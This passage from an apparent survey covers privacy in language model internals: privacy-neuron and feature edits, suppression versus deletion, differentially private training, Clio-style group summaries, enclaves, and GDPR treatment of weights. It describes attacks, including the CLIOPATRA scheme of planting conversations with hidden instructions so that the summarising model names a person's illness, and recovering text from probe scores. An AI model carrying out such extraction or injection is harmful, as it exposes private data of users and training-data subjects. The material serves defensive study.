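In Llama, setting 2,000 features to zero reduced leakage from 2.92% to 0.0% and the score from 65.77 to 64.60. Frikha and colleagues conclude that features are better targets than the raw entries of an activation. The advantage is clearest when they set entries to zero, but that comparison is uneven because 2,000 entries are most of the 2,304 in Gemma's activation and only 3% of the dictionary. With steering, the dictionary's benefit depended on how they chose the direction. When the direction came from a probe on all the entries, Gemma scored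 57.96 with the dictionary and 56.68 without it at α = −300, and leaked almost nothing in either case. The dictionary made less difference to Gemma's score when the probe used only the top entries, and it lowered scores when they steered by the average difference.

The attack was also easy to defend against. It combined 3,300 names with four fixed templates, such as "The email address of" followed by the name, to make 13,200 prompts. The defence cut the number of successful prompts from about 680 to one or none. The attacker did not adapt to the defence, reword the prompts or have access to the model's internals.

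Lee and colleagues point out that these tests cannot show whether PrivacyScalpel suppresses particular people's email addresses or just makes the model worse at writing anything in email-address format. If it does the latter, a customer-service assistant might be unable to give out its own company's email address, and the model might still reveal a memorized address in another format.

This worry is reasonable because most features in Lee and colleagues' own experiments did no better than random directions. At three of the nine layers they studied, the usual selection method picked the same feature for names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. Only one feature, for names in Llama, passed all their checks, and changing it moved the model's scores on medical and general questions by at most one point. Changing two features that failed lowered the scores by 12 to 34 points.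 But Lee and colleagues changed one feature at a time and ran no extraction attacks, while PrivacyScalpel changes hundreds of features. Their results therefore do not refute PrivacyScalpel, but they do show that it needs a comparison with random directions.

### Privacy neurons

An older approach looks for individual neurons, the units inside a model's layers, that help it produce private text. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, called them privacy neurons. Their method raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value β in m = 20 steps and adds up how strongly the probability P of the private text responds:

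score = (β/m) Σ ∂P/∂w, evaluated at w = β/m, 2β/m, …, β

The method then sets the highest-scoring neurons to zero. Wu and colleagues tried this on BERT after training it on the Enron emails. For phone numbers they measured exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value)

Exposure measures how high the true number ranks when the model orders all possible numbers by probability, and each extra point halves the guesses an attacker needs. Setting 200 neurons to zero reduced the average exposure of 20 memorized phone numbers from 15.74 to 9.78, so an attacker would need about 60 times as many guesses. The numbers were still roughly 300 times easier to guess than with a BERT model that had never seen the emails, where exposure was 1.58. The results for names barely changed.

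Editing neurons to protect some people's data can also expose other people's. In *Mitigating Privacy Seesaw in Large Language Models*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2024) used DEPN to protect 22 phone numbers in GPT-2. None of the 22 became more exposed, but 977 other phone numbers in the emails did. When they targeted all 93 numbers that the model had memorized, 842 others became more exposed. Their remedy, APNEAP, adds synthetic examples of private data and steers the chosen neurons instead of setting them to zero.

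*PATCH* (Hughes, Duddu and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation for these side effects. It traces the connections between attention heads that help small models produce names, places and nationalities from European court judgments. The circuits for different kinds of data used many of the same heads but shared only 23% to 50% of their most important connections. Switching off a whole head or neuron may therefore disturb the recall of other data. The paper's method instead edits only the connections that all the circuits share.

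An attacker recovered 8.5% of the training data's personal details from GPT2-Medium before PATCH was applied and 1.2% afterward. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from about 9 to 10. APNEAP reduced leakage much less in the same study. Combining PATCH with differential privacy brought the share below 1%, but about 80% of the details that GPT2-Large still produced were real, so an attacker could trust most of them.

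In *Prune the Leaky Neurons*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) fine-tune one copy of a model on the real records and another on the same records with the personal details replaced. They then remove the neurons that push the first copy's activations away from the second's when a real name is present. The table shows how many training names an attacker extracted from Gemma 2 2B after each defence, and the perplexity on new text relative to the unaltered model. Their method and random pruning each removed 1.6% of the neurons.

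| Defence | Names, synthetic records | Relative perplexity | Names, court cases | Relative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 474 | 1.00 | 126 | 1.00 |
| Random pruning | 489 | 1.15 | 80 | 1.06 |
| DEPN | 91 | 258 | 8 | 128 |
| Shaaban and Elmahallawy | 59 | 0.86 | 9 | 1.16 |

The comparison with random pruning makes this stronger evidence than most, because it shows that the choice of neurons matters, at least in this model, and that DEPN protected names here only by badly damaging the model. But a second attack, in which the attacker picked a missing name from 50 candidates, still succeeded 26% of the time on court cases and 44% on restaurant and shop reviews, compared with 2% for guessing. The same amount of pruning made the smallest Llama model's perplexity on reviews 12 times higher.

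Removing neurons linked to names did little to protect places or organisations. Protection may also depend on the language. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025) finds that some neurons contribute to leaks in every language and others only in particular ones, so a developer who tests a fix only in English could miss a leak in French.

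Stopping a model from recalling a name can cause it to give a wrong name instead. In one example from *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models* (2024), a model with its privacy neurons switched off replaced the correct name with another from the prompt. If the sentence had been about a debt or a diagnosis, the edit would have caused the model to attribute it to the wrong person.

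### Suppression and deletion

*Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines deletion as removing information from every layer of a model. With suppression, the information stays in the middle layers but the model stops expressing it. The difference may not matter to someone who can only send prompts, provided the suppression also holds when questions are reworded, but it matters a great deal to someone who can change the model.

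PrivacyScalpel suppresses personal data without removing it. It alters activations while the model runs but leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without it. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) make this objection to all such methods and propose fine-tuning the model so that it no longer activates the unwanted features. They tested this on hazardous biology and hacking, not personal data. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 68% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its general knowledge score fell by less than one point. An attacker can't just switch this change off, but low scores and inactive features don't prove that the knowledge is gone.

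Pruning goes further because any copy the developer releases also lacks the removed connections. But the model may still hold the same data elsewhere, and Shaaban and Elmahallawy warn that the data could resurface after more fine-tuning or after someone rounds the weights to save memory.

Other studies suggest why hidden data comes back. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) finds that unlearning tends to create neurons that suppress an answer, while leaving much of the original neurons' influence in place. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), fine-tuning on unrelated material brought erased knowledge back, and the weights moved in a consistent direction relative to the erasure, not at random. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) partly recovered a suppressed signal in a very small network by restoring a single number from an earlier version of the model. This method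 requires the earlier version, and the study does not show that language models behave the same way.

Jang and colleagues tried to measure the difference directly in image classifiers that had unlearned one category, such as birds. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features for that category, then moved the unlearned model's values towards the original model's:

new value = unlearned value + α(original value − unlearned value), with α = 10

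If the classifier recognised birds again, the information counted as suppressed. For two of the 12 unlearning methods, accuracy on birds went from 0% to 100% at all three layers tested. It stayed at 0% for a method that resets whole layers.

This test can easily overstate how much information remains. Part of the signal comes from the original model, amplified tenfold, so a recovery may only show that the later layers can still use that signal. The test also "restored" birds, with 96% to 99.6% accuracy, in a classifier retrained without any bird pictures. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the model's earlier training on a much larger collection of images. A general concept such as a bird can survive this way, but a model never trained on a particular phone number could not contain it.

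### Answering a request for erasure

Suppose Maria Keller asks a company to erase her phone number from its model. Whether or not the law requires this, the company would need evidence that the model had stored the number, that editing the model removed it, and that it would not come back.

Exposure is a simple way to start, and it requires only token probabilities. If the model contains no information about the number, every rank is equally likely and exposure averages about 1.4, close to the 1.58 Wu and colleagues found in the BERT model not trained on the emails. An exposure of 10 or more would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. The company would have to compare her number with others that share its area code and format, because a model can predict those parts without having memorized her number.

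A high result is good evidence that the number is still in the model, but a low one shows only that the model does not favour it after that particular prompt. The company would then need to examine the model's internals. A probe needs many examples to learn from, however, and one person provides very few. Its result also means little without the same test on a model that never saw her data. If the original is a small fine-tuned model, the company could train this comparison model, but it could then simply use the new model and delete the original. Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, which is why the company wanted to edit the original.

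*The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) looks for a sign that takes fewer resources to measure, based on how fragmented a model's activations are when it answers questions about an unlearned subject. Across all the models and methods, this fragmentation had a correlation of about 0.5 with how well one type of attack recovered the knowledge. The correlation was 0.85 at the best layer, but that figure comes from only 11 training runs. It was weak for some other attacks. Such a measure could help a developer choose between unlearning methods, but it could not establish that one person's number had been removed.

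Even complete retraining can create new privacy risks. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found that when they removed some people's email addresses and retrained, other people's addresses became extractable. They also found addresses that a model did not reveal soon after seeing them but did reveal after training on later text. Of 177 such cases, all but 10 disappeared when the researchers removed later passages that overlapped with the address, for instance by containing the same first name. The company would therefore have to repeat its tests after each round of training and include the data of people who had never complained.

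To answer Maria Keller credibly, the company would describe what it changed and which tests it ran, including reworded questions, other languages and further fine-tuning. It would also compare the results with those for numbers the model had never seen. The company might then be able to say that it can no longer recover her number by those methods. To run the tests, it would have to keep her number or ask her for it again.

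### Who benefits from a map of personal data

A developer who finds the neurons or features behind a leak can suppress them, and an attacker could strengthen them. Marchyok and colleagues found a single direction that increased leakage when added and reduced it when subtracted. They also report that an attacker who tampers with the training data can build the direction into the weights.

Such a map is of little use to anyone who can't read or change the model's activations. If the weights are secret, outsiders who can only send prompts gain almost nothing from it, while the developer can use it to find and reduce leaks. The main risk then is an employee or contractor with access to both the map and the model's internals. The list of records used to make the map may be more dangerous than the map itself. Shaaban and Elmahallawy's method, for example, starts by identifying the people whose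 names the model leaks.

Once the weights are public, attackers can use the map on every downloaded copy, but the developer can no longer correct those copies. The best time to make a map is therefore before release. Publishing a corrected version later could also help attackers, who can compare it with the original to see what the developer changed. No study described here has tested that attack on personal data in a language model, but the recovery in *Hidden not Deleted* relied on an earlier version in much the same way.

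A capable attacker could make another map even if this one were kept secret. UniLeak needed no real personal data, and PrivacyScalpel's feature selection worked nearly as well with 1% of its examples, or about 15 texts. Publishing a map mainly saves such an attacker time, and it lets outside researchers check whether a defence works. The studies of PrivacyScalpel, PATCH, and Shaaban and Elmahallawy's method all assume an attacker who can only query the model, so their low leakage rates apply much more to a hosted chatbot than to a model anyone can download.

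## Ways to study model internals without exposing people

Editing personal data out of a finished model may not remove all of it. Developers and researchers can also limit exposure beforehand, through how they train the model, which prompts they run, what results they release and what they store. No single method protects both users and training-data subjects. Differentially private training gives training-data subjects a mathematical guarantee, but it greatly reduces the model's quality and does nothing for people who later type prompts into it. Most methods that protect users restrict who sees the raw data, and they can fail if the results themselves identify someone.

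### Differentially private training

A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Including a record can therefore make any outcome at most e^ε times as probable, apart from a small allowance δ.

This definition limits every membership test. Suppose an employer tests whether an employee's message was in an addiction clinic's training data, and let S be all the models for which the test would answer yes. If the message was in the data, the probability that the clinic's model falls in S is the test's true-positive rate. If it was not, the same probability is the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

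true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

For ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.39, so at a false-positive rate of 1% and with a negligible δ, no test can find more than about 7.4% of the training records. An employer who starts out 10% sure that someone's record is in the training data could become at most about 45% sure.

The limit covers tests that use the weights, the activations or future interpretability tools, because S can depend on anything in the model. It is an upper bound, so real tests may do worse. The output-based test by Banaei and colleagues found only 3.8% of members at the same false-positive rate, about half of what an ε of 2 would allow.

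Developers usually obtain the guarantee with DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent. It caps the length of each example's gradient at a fixed value to limit that example's effect, then adds enough random noise to obscure each example's contribution. Large batches help because they spread the noise over more examples.

Google used this method to train *VaultGemma* (2025), which has 1 billion parameters. At its release, it was the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may hold several short documents or part of a long one. The developers sampled some documents up to seven times, and each repeat counts as a separate record.

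A person whose data appears in several sequences therefore has much weaker protection. For k sequences, the general rule replaces ε with kε. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the maximum true-positive rate rises from 7.4% for one sequence to about 55% for two and almost 100% for three. A phone number that appears on dozens of web pages has practically no formal protection, although the model may still not memorize it.

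In practice VaultGemma seems to memorize very little. Its developers gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or close matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model produced some. The table shows the accompanying loss of accuracy, in percent.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
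| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's developers say it performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Some of its gap with Gemma 3 may come from its use of the older Gemma 2 design and training data.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (September 2026), which still used VaultGemma as its private model, found that VaultGemma also made more false statements than Gemma 3 1B. Its average score for factual accuracy on science topics was 39.5%, compared with 50.4%. A private model may therefore reveal fewer true facts about people and invent more false ones.

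A less demanding option is to apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning. This would suit the clinic, whose patients' messages are added at that stage, but it leaves everyone in the original training data unprotected. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

Researchers can run any probe, feature dictionary or steering experiment on VaultGemma and publish the results without weakening its privacy guarantee. But they can't use it to study how models memorize personal data, since it shows no measurable memorization. VaultGemma is also small, so findings from it may not hold in much larger models.

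The guarantee also covers only the training data. If a user tells VaultGemma that her daughter starts chemotherapy on Monday, the activations still depend on that message, and the training does not make them harder to invert. Adding noise to the activations is a separate defence, but enough noise to stop the attacks has generally ruined the model's answers.

### Synthetic, public and consented prompts

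The simplest way to protect users is to study the model on prompts that no user wrote. This works well for questions about how a model represents grammar or arithmetic, but less well for questions about what happens in real use.

Synthetic conversations are least realistic on harmful subjects, where safety researchers most need them. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used 19,476 transcripts written by Claude to test a system that sorts conversations by subject. The system put 94% into the right category, but only 84% of a second set about harmful or unethical subjects. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which also lowered the quality of the harmful conversations it wrote. A probe trained on such data to detect misuse could learn to recognise half-hearted imitations rather than real misuse.

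Public collections contain real conversations, but from unusual users. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat had many requests to write prompts for an image generator, and that LMSYS-Chat-1M had many attempts to test a model's limits. Both were less common among Claude's users.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which this difference caused errors. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit evaluator, each wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. They first tried the questions on WildChat, where they could check Claude's answers against the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's own traffic, and the errors were hard to catch because nobody could read those conversations. A probe developed on WildChat could fail in the same way. Public conversations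 also carry privacy risk, since many of those in WildChat contain sensitive information.

A third option is to ask users for permission. In the pilot, the coding conversations came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. For a separate series of interviews, Anthropic tells participants that it may share their responses with outside researchers, depending on choices they make during the session. This permission is more specific, so it is more likely to match what participants expect.

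Asking users for consent leaves two problems that a better consent form would not fix. A user can agree to have her own messages studied, but she can't agree on behalf of the daughter or colleague she writes about. And people with something to hide are probably less likely to agree, so a study of consenting users may miss the conversations in which a privacy failure would do the most harm.

### Summaries of groups

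Clio, which Anthropic has renamed Anthropic Insights, lets analysts study real conversations without reading them. Claude first writes a short summary of each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. A second model converts the summaries to vectors, and a standard algorithm groups similar ones. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. Claude, again instructed to leave out private details, then writes a title and description for each remaining group. A final check removes descriptions that still contain private details. The analyst sees only the remaining descriptions and counts.

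Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information remained at each stage, counting anything that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% contained such information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. A language model made these judgements, and it had been right on 98% of test examples.

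These protections limit what the analyst sees but do not reduce the data the company holds. Some authorised staff, such as those who enforce Anthropic's usage rules, can open example conversations from a group.

For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave the group descriptions to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users. The specialists identified nobody, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

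The specialists worked from finished results, so their audit did not cover an attacker who plants conversations. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested that attack in *CLIOPATRA*, using their own copy of Clio with a minimum group size of 50. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and submits 49 conversations that resemble one the person might have had. If the person's real conversation is grouped with them, the group reaches the minimum. Instructions hidden in the planted text then cause the summarising model to name the person's illness.

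Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on 100 invented patients to avoid attacking real ones. When the copy of Clio ran on Claude models, the attack identified the right illness for 34% of them, or 39% with a language model's help reading the results. Guessing from the known facts alone was right for 22%. A cautious version of the attack produced an answer for only 17% of patients but was right every time. These tests left out Clio's final privacy check, though Annamalai and colleagues report that such checks also miss major leaks. Among 100,000 conversations, an attacker who knew five symptoms could still extract the illness of 2% of the patients with certainty.

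Anthropic considers the attack possible but impractical, partly because the company samples conversations at random and publishes the sampling period only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's details in advance, and that malicious actors reportedly already have huge numbers of conversations with Claude.

Random sampling is the stronger of Anthropic's arguments. If a study uses one conversation in a thousand, an attacker must plant about 49,000 conversations to expect 49 in the sample, and the target's own conversation will be missing from the sample 99.9% of the time. A system that analyses all of a company's traffic would not have this protection.

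Differential privacy protects against planted conversations at any sample size, because the guarantee holds for every possible set of other records. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system similar to Clio built on this principle. The system adds noise when it forms groups, and selects keywords with differential privacy before using them to write summaries.

Google applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images, as Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) report in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation*. The total ε was at most 0.04, so a test with a false-positive rate of 1% could detect a given conversation's presence in the sample at most 1.04% of the time. The researchers also dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations. The noise prevented precise comparisons of how users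 worded their requests for different purposes. The privacy guarantee covers single conversations, so for someone with 100 in the sample, the limit on ε would rise to 4 and the maximum detection rate to about 55%.

### Applying group rules to features

The same approach could work for a model's features. An operator could run a feature dictionary on live traffic, count the users whose conversations activate each feature, and release only the counts above a minimum. A model could also replace the example passages that usually accompany a feature with a description based on many users' passages, as Clio does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with their verbalizer when they reported only the share of conversations in which Claude seemed to suspect a test.

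No published system appears to apply a minimum group size to a chatbot's features to protect privacy. The nearest example comes from a different field. *From Packets to Patterns* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a model of people's encrypted internet traffic and discarded any feature whose strongest activations came from fewer than 40% of the participants. This left 70 of the 512 features. The rule was meant to find behaviour that participants shared, but it also removes the features most likely to single someone out.

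A minimum alone would have the same weakness as in Clio, since an attacker could activate a rare feature from many accounts. Differential privacy would prevent this but would hide much of what researchers want to see. Suppose each user can count towards at most 1,000 features. For ε = 1, the standard method adds noise with a typical size of 1,000 to every count. That is an error of 1% for a feature that 100,000 users activate, but it obscures one that 300 users activate. The noise would therefore hide the rare features that safety researchers often look for, such as those for planning an attack. Counting only a few dozen features chosen in advance would need far less noise, but researchers could not discover anything outside that list.

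### Remote execution, enclaves and encryption

Another approach lets researchers run detailed experiments while withholding the model, the data or both. With remote execution, they send an experiment to the model's host and receive the results. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation supports, does this for large open-weight models. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents the service as a way to widen access to such models, and cautions that the same transparency may help people abuse them. NDIF does not shield training-data subjects, because anyone can download the same weights. Remote execution protects them only if the weights are otherwise secret. The host can also usually see the prompts that researchers send.

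A secure enclave, which is a protected part of a computer, can hide each side's data from the other. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check this fingerprint before sending any data, to make sure that only the program they approved will handle it.

OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a small test that used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for secret assets. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, of which the transfer and computation took just over one. That is tolerable for a fixed test, but interpretability researchers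 often change an experiment dozens of times a day, and each change would need both sides' approval.

A larger pilot in 2026 used real secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with confidential prompts, in a setup that hid the weights from the evaluators and the prompts from Google. The enclave itself adds less than 5% to the computation.

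The evaluators still had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require. An enclave's secrecy depends on the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer not colluding. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model, and its own service verified the chip's signature. The evaluators also could not inspect some of Google's code because it was proprietary.

The pilot tested the model's answers, not its activations, but evaluators could use the same arrangement for probes. Trask, Messing and colleagues list activation probing and steering among the reasons evaluators ask for weights. Enclaves can also protect ordinary users from the company that runs the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service and an Anthropic design of this kind. If a user's prompt exists only inside an enclave, the operator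 can study the resulting activations only through an approved probe that also runs inside it.

Encrypted computation removes the need to trust a chip. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer that only the key holder can read. Like secure multi-party computation, it is far too slow for routine research on a large language model because of the model's nonlinear steps. A linear probe has no such steps, since w·h + b needs only multiplication and addition. A company could therefore encrypt its model's activations and let an outsider score them with a secret probe, though it would first have to compute the activations without encryption.

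Cascade and similar designs, which divide a prompt among several computers, are faster but offer weaker assurance. *Reconstruction Attack-Resistant Inference Paradigm for LLM Cloud Services* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes another distributed design and reports that it has good resistance to attacks that reconstruct prompts and combines well with low-precision arithmetic.

### What permitted results can reveal

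Enclaves and encryption protect data during a computation, but the answer can still reveal some of it. Trask, Messing and colleagues give the classic example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their balances. Even one answer tells the poorer millionaire that the other has more money. If she could repeat the comparison with invented balances, she would need only 20 answers to find the other's exact balance, provided she knew it lay within a given million-dollar range.

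Probe scores can also expose text. If a host never releases activations but lets researchers choose a direction w and see the score w·h, where h is the activation for a particular token, each score gives one linear equation in the entries of h. In Llama-3.1-8B, h has 4,096 entries, so the scores for 4,096 linearly independent directions determine all of h, and an attacker with the weights can then recover the text. Rounding the scores would make this harder but not impossible.

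Totals can also expose individuals. If a probe flags 312 users in a group of 1,000, and 311 when the researcher repeats the count without Maria Keller, the probe must have flagged her. Both groups are far above any reasonable minimum size. Even a single table can reveal one conversation's category, as an example in Anthropic's appendix shows. In a group of 100 conversations, 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the one the system suppressed must show high frustration. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person or organisation.

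For training-data subjects, the risk comes from the text a model writes. A host that lets visitors add a steering vector and read the output allows the kind of extraction UniLeak performs, even if the weights never leave its servers. Filtering the output for phone numbers and addresses would catch only some of the personal information extracted.

Hosts can reduce these leaks by approving a fixed set of analyses in advance and limiting how often each researcher can run them. They can also add noise with a differential-privacy guarantee, but they must then track the total ε, because the values for separate queries add up. Ten queries at ε = 0.1 give the same overall guarantee as one at ε = 1. Once the total reaches the limit, the host must refuse all further queries about the same data.

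### What to store and for how long

An operator that needs only the answer to a particular question can store a probe's score and discard the activation, which greatly limits how much text can be recovered. Ten 16-bit scores for a whole conversation hold 160 bits, enough to identify about nine tokens from Llama's vocabulary. If the operator stores ten scores for every token, however, each token again has far more than the 17 bits needed to identify it.

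Making a log smaller doesn't necessarily make it safer. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* found that discarding most of an image model's activation reduced the amount of data much faster than it reduced the leakage. Some reduced activations were no longer much use for the model's own task but still exposed people.

Storing scores also doesn't hide the trait that a probe measures. Anyone who opens a file with a column of scores labelled "depression" can see which users are likely to be ill, whereas someone with an activation log would need the right tools to find out. The operator could keep only the number of users above a threshold, but then it could not correct one person's false score. It also could not apply a better probe to old conversations, which is the main reason researchers want to keep activations.

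How long an operator needs to keep activations depends on why it collected them. A misuse monitor that scores each token as the model runs can discard the activation immediately. Someone investigating a flagged conversation may need activations for weeks, but only from that conversation. If an operator logs a million conversations a day, a breach could expose 30 million of them if it keeps them for 30 days, or 7 million if it keeps them for a week.

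Activations should be deleted no later than the text they came from. If a company deletes conversations after 30 days but keeps every token's activation for a year, anyone with the activations and the model's weights can recover most of the text for the whole year. The same deadline should apply to backups, researchers' copies and example passages attached to features. Probes and dictionaries trained on the activations are harder to deal with, because deleting the activations does not remove what the probes and dictionaries learned from them.

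The table shows how much each method limits each kind of exposure and what research it makes harder. For users, the table covers exposure of both the text of their messages and the traits someone could infer from those messages.

| Method | Users' text | Users' traits | Memorized personal data | Membership in training data | Research it makes harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | No | No | Yes, for data in few sequences | Yes, for text in few sequences | Work on memorization and on the most capable models |
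| Synthetic prompts | Yes | Yes | No | No | Behaviour in real use |
| Public or consented prompts | Protects other users only | Protects other users only | No | No | Behaviour of users who would not agree |
| Group summaries with a minimum size | Mostly, from analysts | Mostly, from analysts | No | No | Rare behaviour and checks on single cases |
| Group summaries with differential privacy | Yes, per conversation | Yes, per conversation | No | No | Rare behaviour and fine comparisons |
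| Remote execution | Not from the host | Not from the host | Only if weights are secret and outputs restricted | Only if weights are secret and results restricted | Experiments the host does not allow |
| Secure enclave | Yes, except through results | Yes, except through results | Only if outputs are restricted | Only if results are restricted | Work that needs frequent changes |
| Encrypted computation | Yes, except through results | Yes, except through results | Only if outputs are restricted | Only if results are restricted | Almost anything on a large model |
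| Storing scores only | Mostly, if scores are few | No | No | No | New questions about old conversations |
| Early deletion | Yes, after deletion | Yes, if scores go too | No | No | Long-term studies |

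## How data protection law treats weights, activations and inferences

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see the personal data a company holds about them, to correct it and, in many cases, to have it erased. These rights apply to a language model's weights, activations and inferred traits only if those count as personal data. For a company that runs the model, a complete log of a user's activations almost certainly counts as personal data. An inferred trait usually does too, even if it is wrong. Weights are harder to classify because their status depends on what someone could realistically extract from them, and a better extraction tool can change that.

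### What makes information personal

Under the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to a person whom somebody has identified or could identify. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains both parts of this definition in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Information relates to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. Location data that a taxi company collects to plan routes, for instance, also relates to the drivers if it shows when they take a break. A person is identifiable, even without a name, if somebody can distinguish them from others and so treat them differently. For example, a chatbot operator that knows a user only by an account number can still give that account different answers.

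Data is personal only if its holder can identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, time, available technology and any other accessible information. Data can count as anonymous if the likelihood of identification is insignificant, even if it is not zero. The EDPB lists rogue employees and cybercriminals among those whose means may matter, and cautions against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, so some details may change.

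### Weights

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) that language models store no personal data, so merely storing a model is not processing under the GDPR. The authority reasoned that a trained model lacks a "direct, targeted association to individuals", according to Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024). On this view, people would still have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*. Someone could therefore ask the operator to stop its chatbot from giving out their phone number, but could not demand that the developer remove the number from the weights.

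Five months later, the EDPB rejected this as a general rule. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it concluded that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous, because the parameters may have "absorbed" some of that data. A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant for every person in the training data:

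1. that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
2. that someone could obtain it through queries, whether or not they meant to.

Both take into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

Interpretability tools matter most for direct extraction, which includes deducing personal data from the model itself with little or no querying. The EDPB notes that measures applied to a model's outputs may reduce the risk of queries revealing personal data without affecting direct extraction. PrivacyScalpel, which suppresses email addresses while the model runs but leaves the weights unchanged, would presumably protect only against extraction through queries.

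The requirement is strict because the likelihood must be insignificant for every person. Even with an average extraction rate as low as the 0.23% that Luo and colleagues found for phone numbers, a regulator would have to consider the few people whose numbers the model reproduced. A developer could reply that outsiders are unlikely to have the prompts that worked.

How the test applies to a lucky guess is less clear. If a model guesses Maria Keller's email address from her name, the answer is personal data once the model outputs it, but this does not show that the weights contained it. The EDPB's summary of the test refers to obtaining personal data of people in the training set. In an earlier paragraph, however, the EDPB asks whether any output "relates" to those people, and it accepts that data extracted from a model may be inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically. On this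 broader reading, a model could fail the test without having memorized anything about the person.

Whether a model counts as anonymous can also depend on who has access to it. A regulator may expect a developer to test a model more thoroughly if anyone can download it than if only employees can use it. Passing those tests is evidence only that the model resists the attacks they covered. If a developer calls its model anonymous but its documents do not show that it took effective steps to make it so, the regulator can find that it failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

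Not all German regulators have followed Hamburg. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the Baden-Württemberg authority noted in October 2024 that a person may be identifiable from numerically coded data in an AI system. The federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes the middle position that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the output. On that view, the same weights might contain personal data for someone with a good extraction tool and a reason to use it, but not for an ordinary user.

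### When a better tool changes a model's status

*Algorithms That Remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) argued that the law could classify some models as personal data. It pointed to membership inference and to attacks that reconstruct features of the training data. If these attacks work, information about the training data can be recovered from the model. The paper treated this classification partly as a thought experiment, to find out which rights would then apply to models and how useful those rights would be. The EDPB cites the paper in its opinion.

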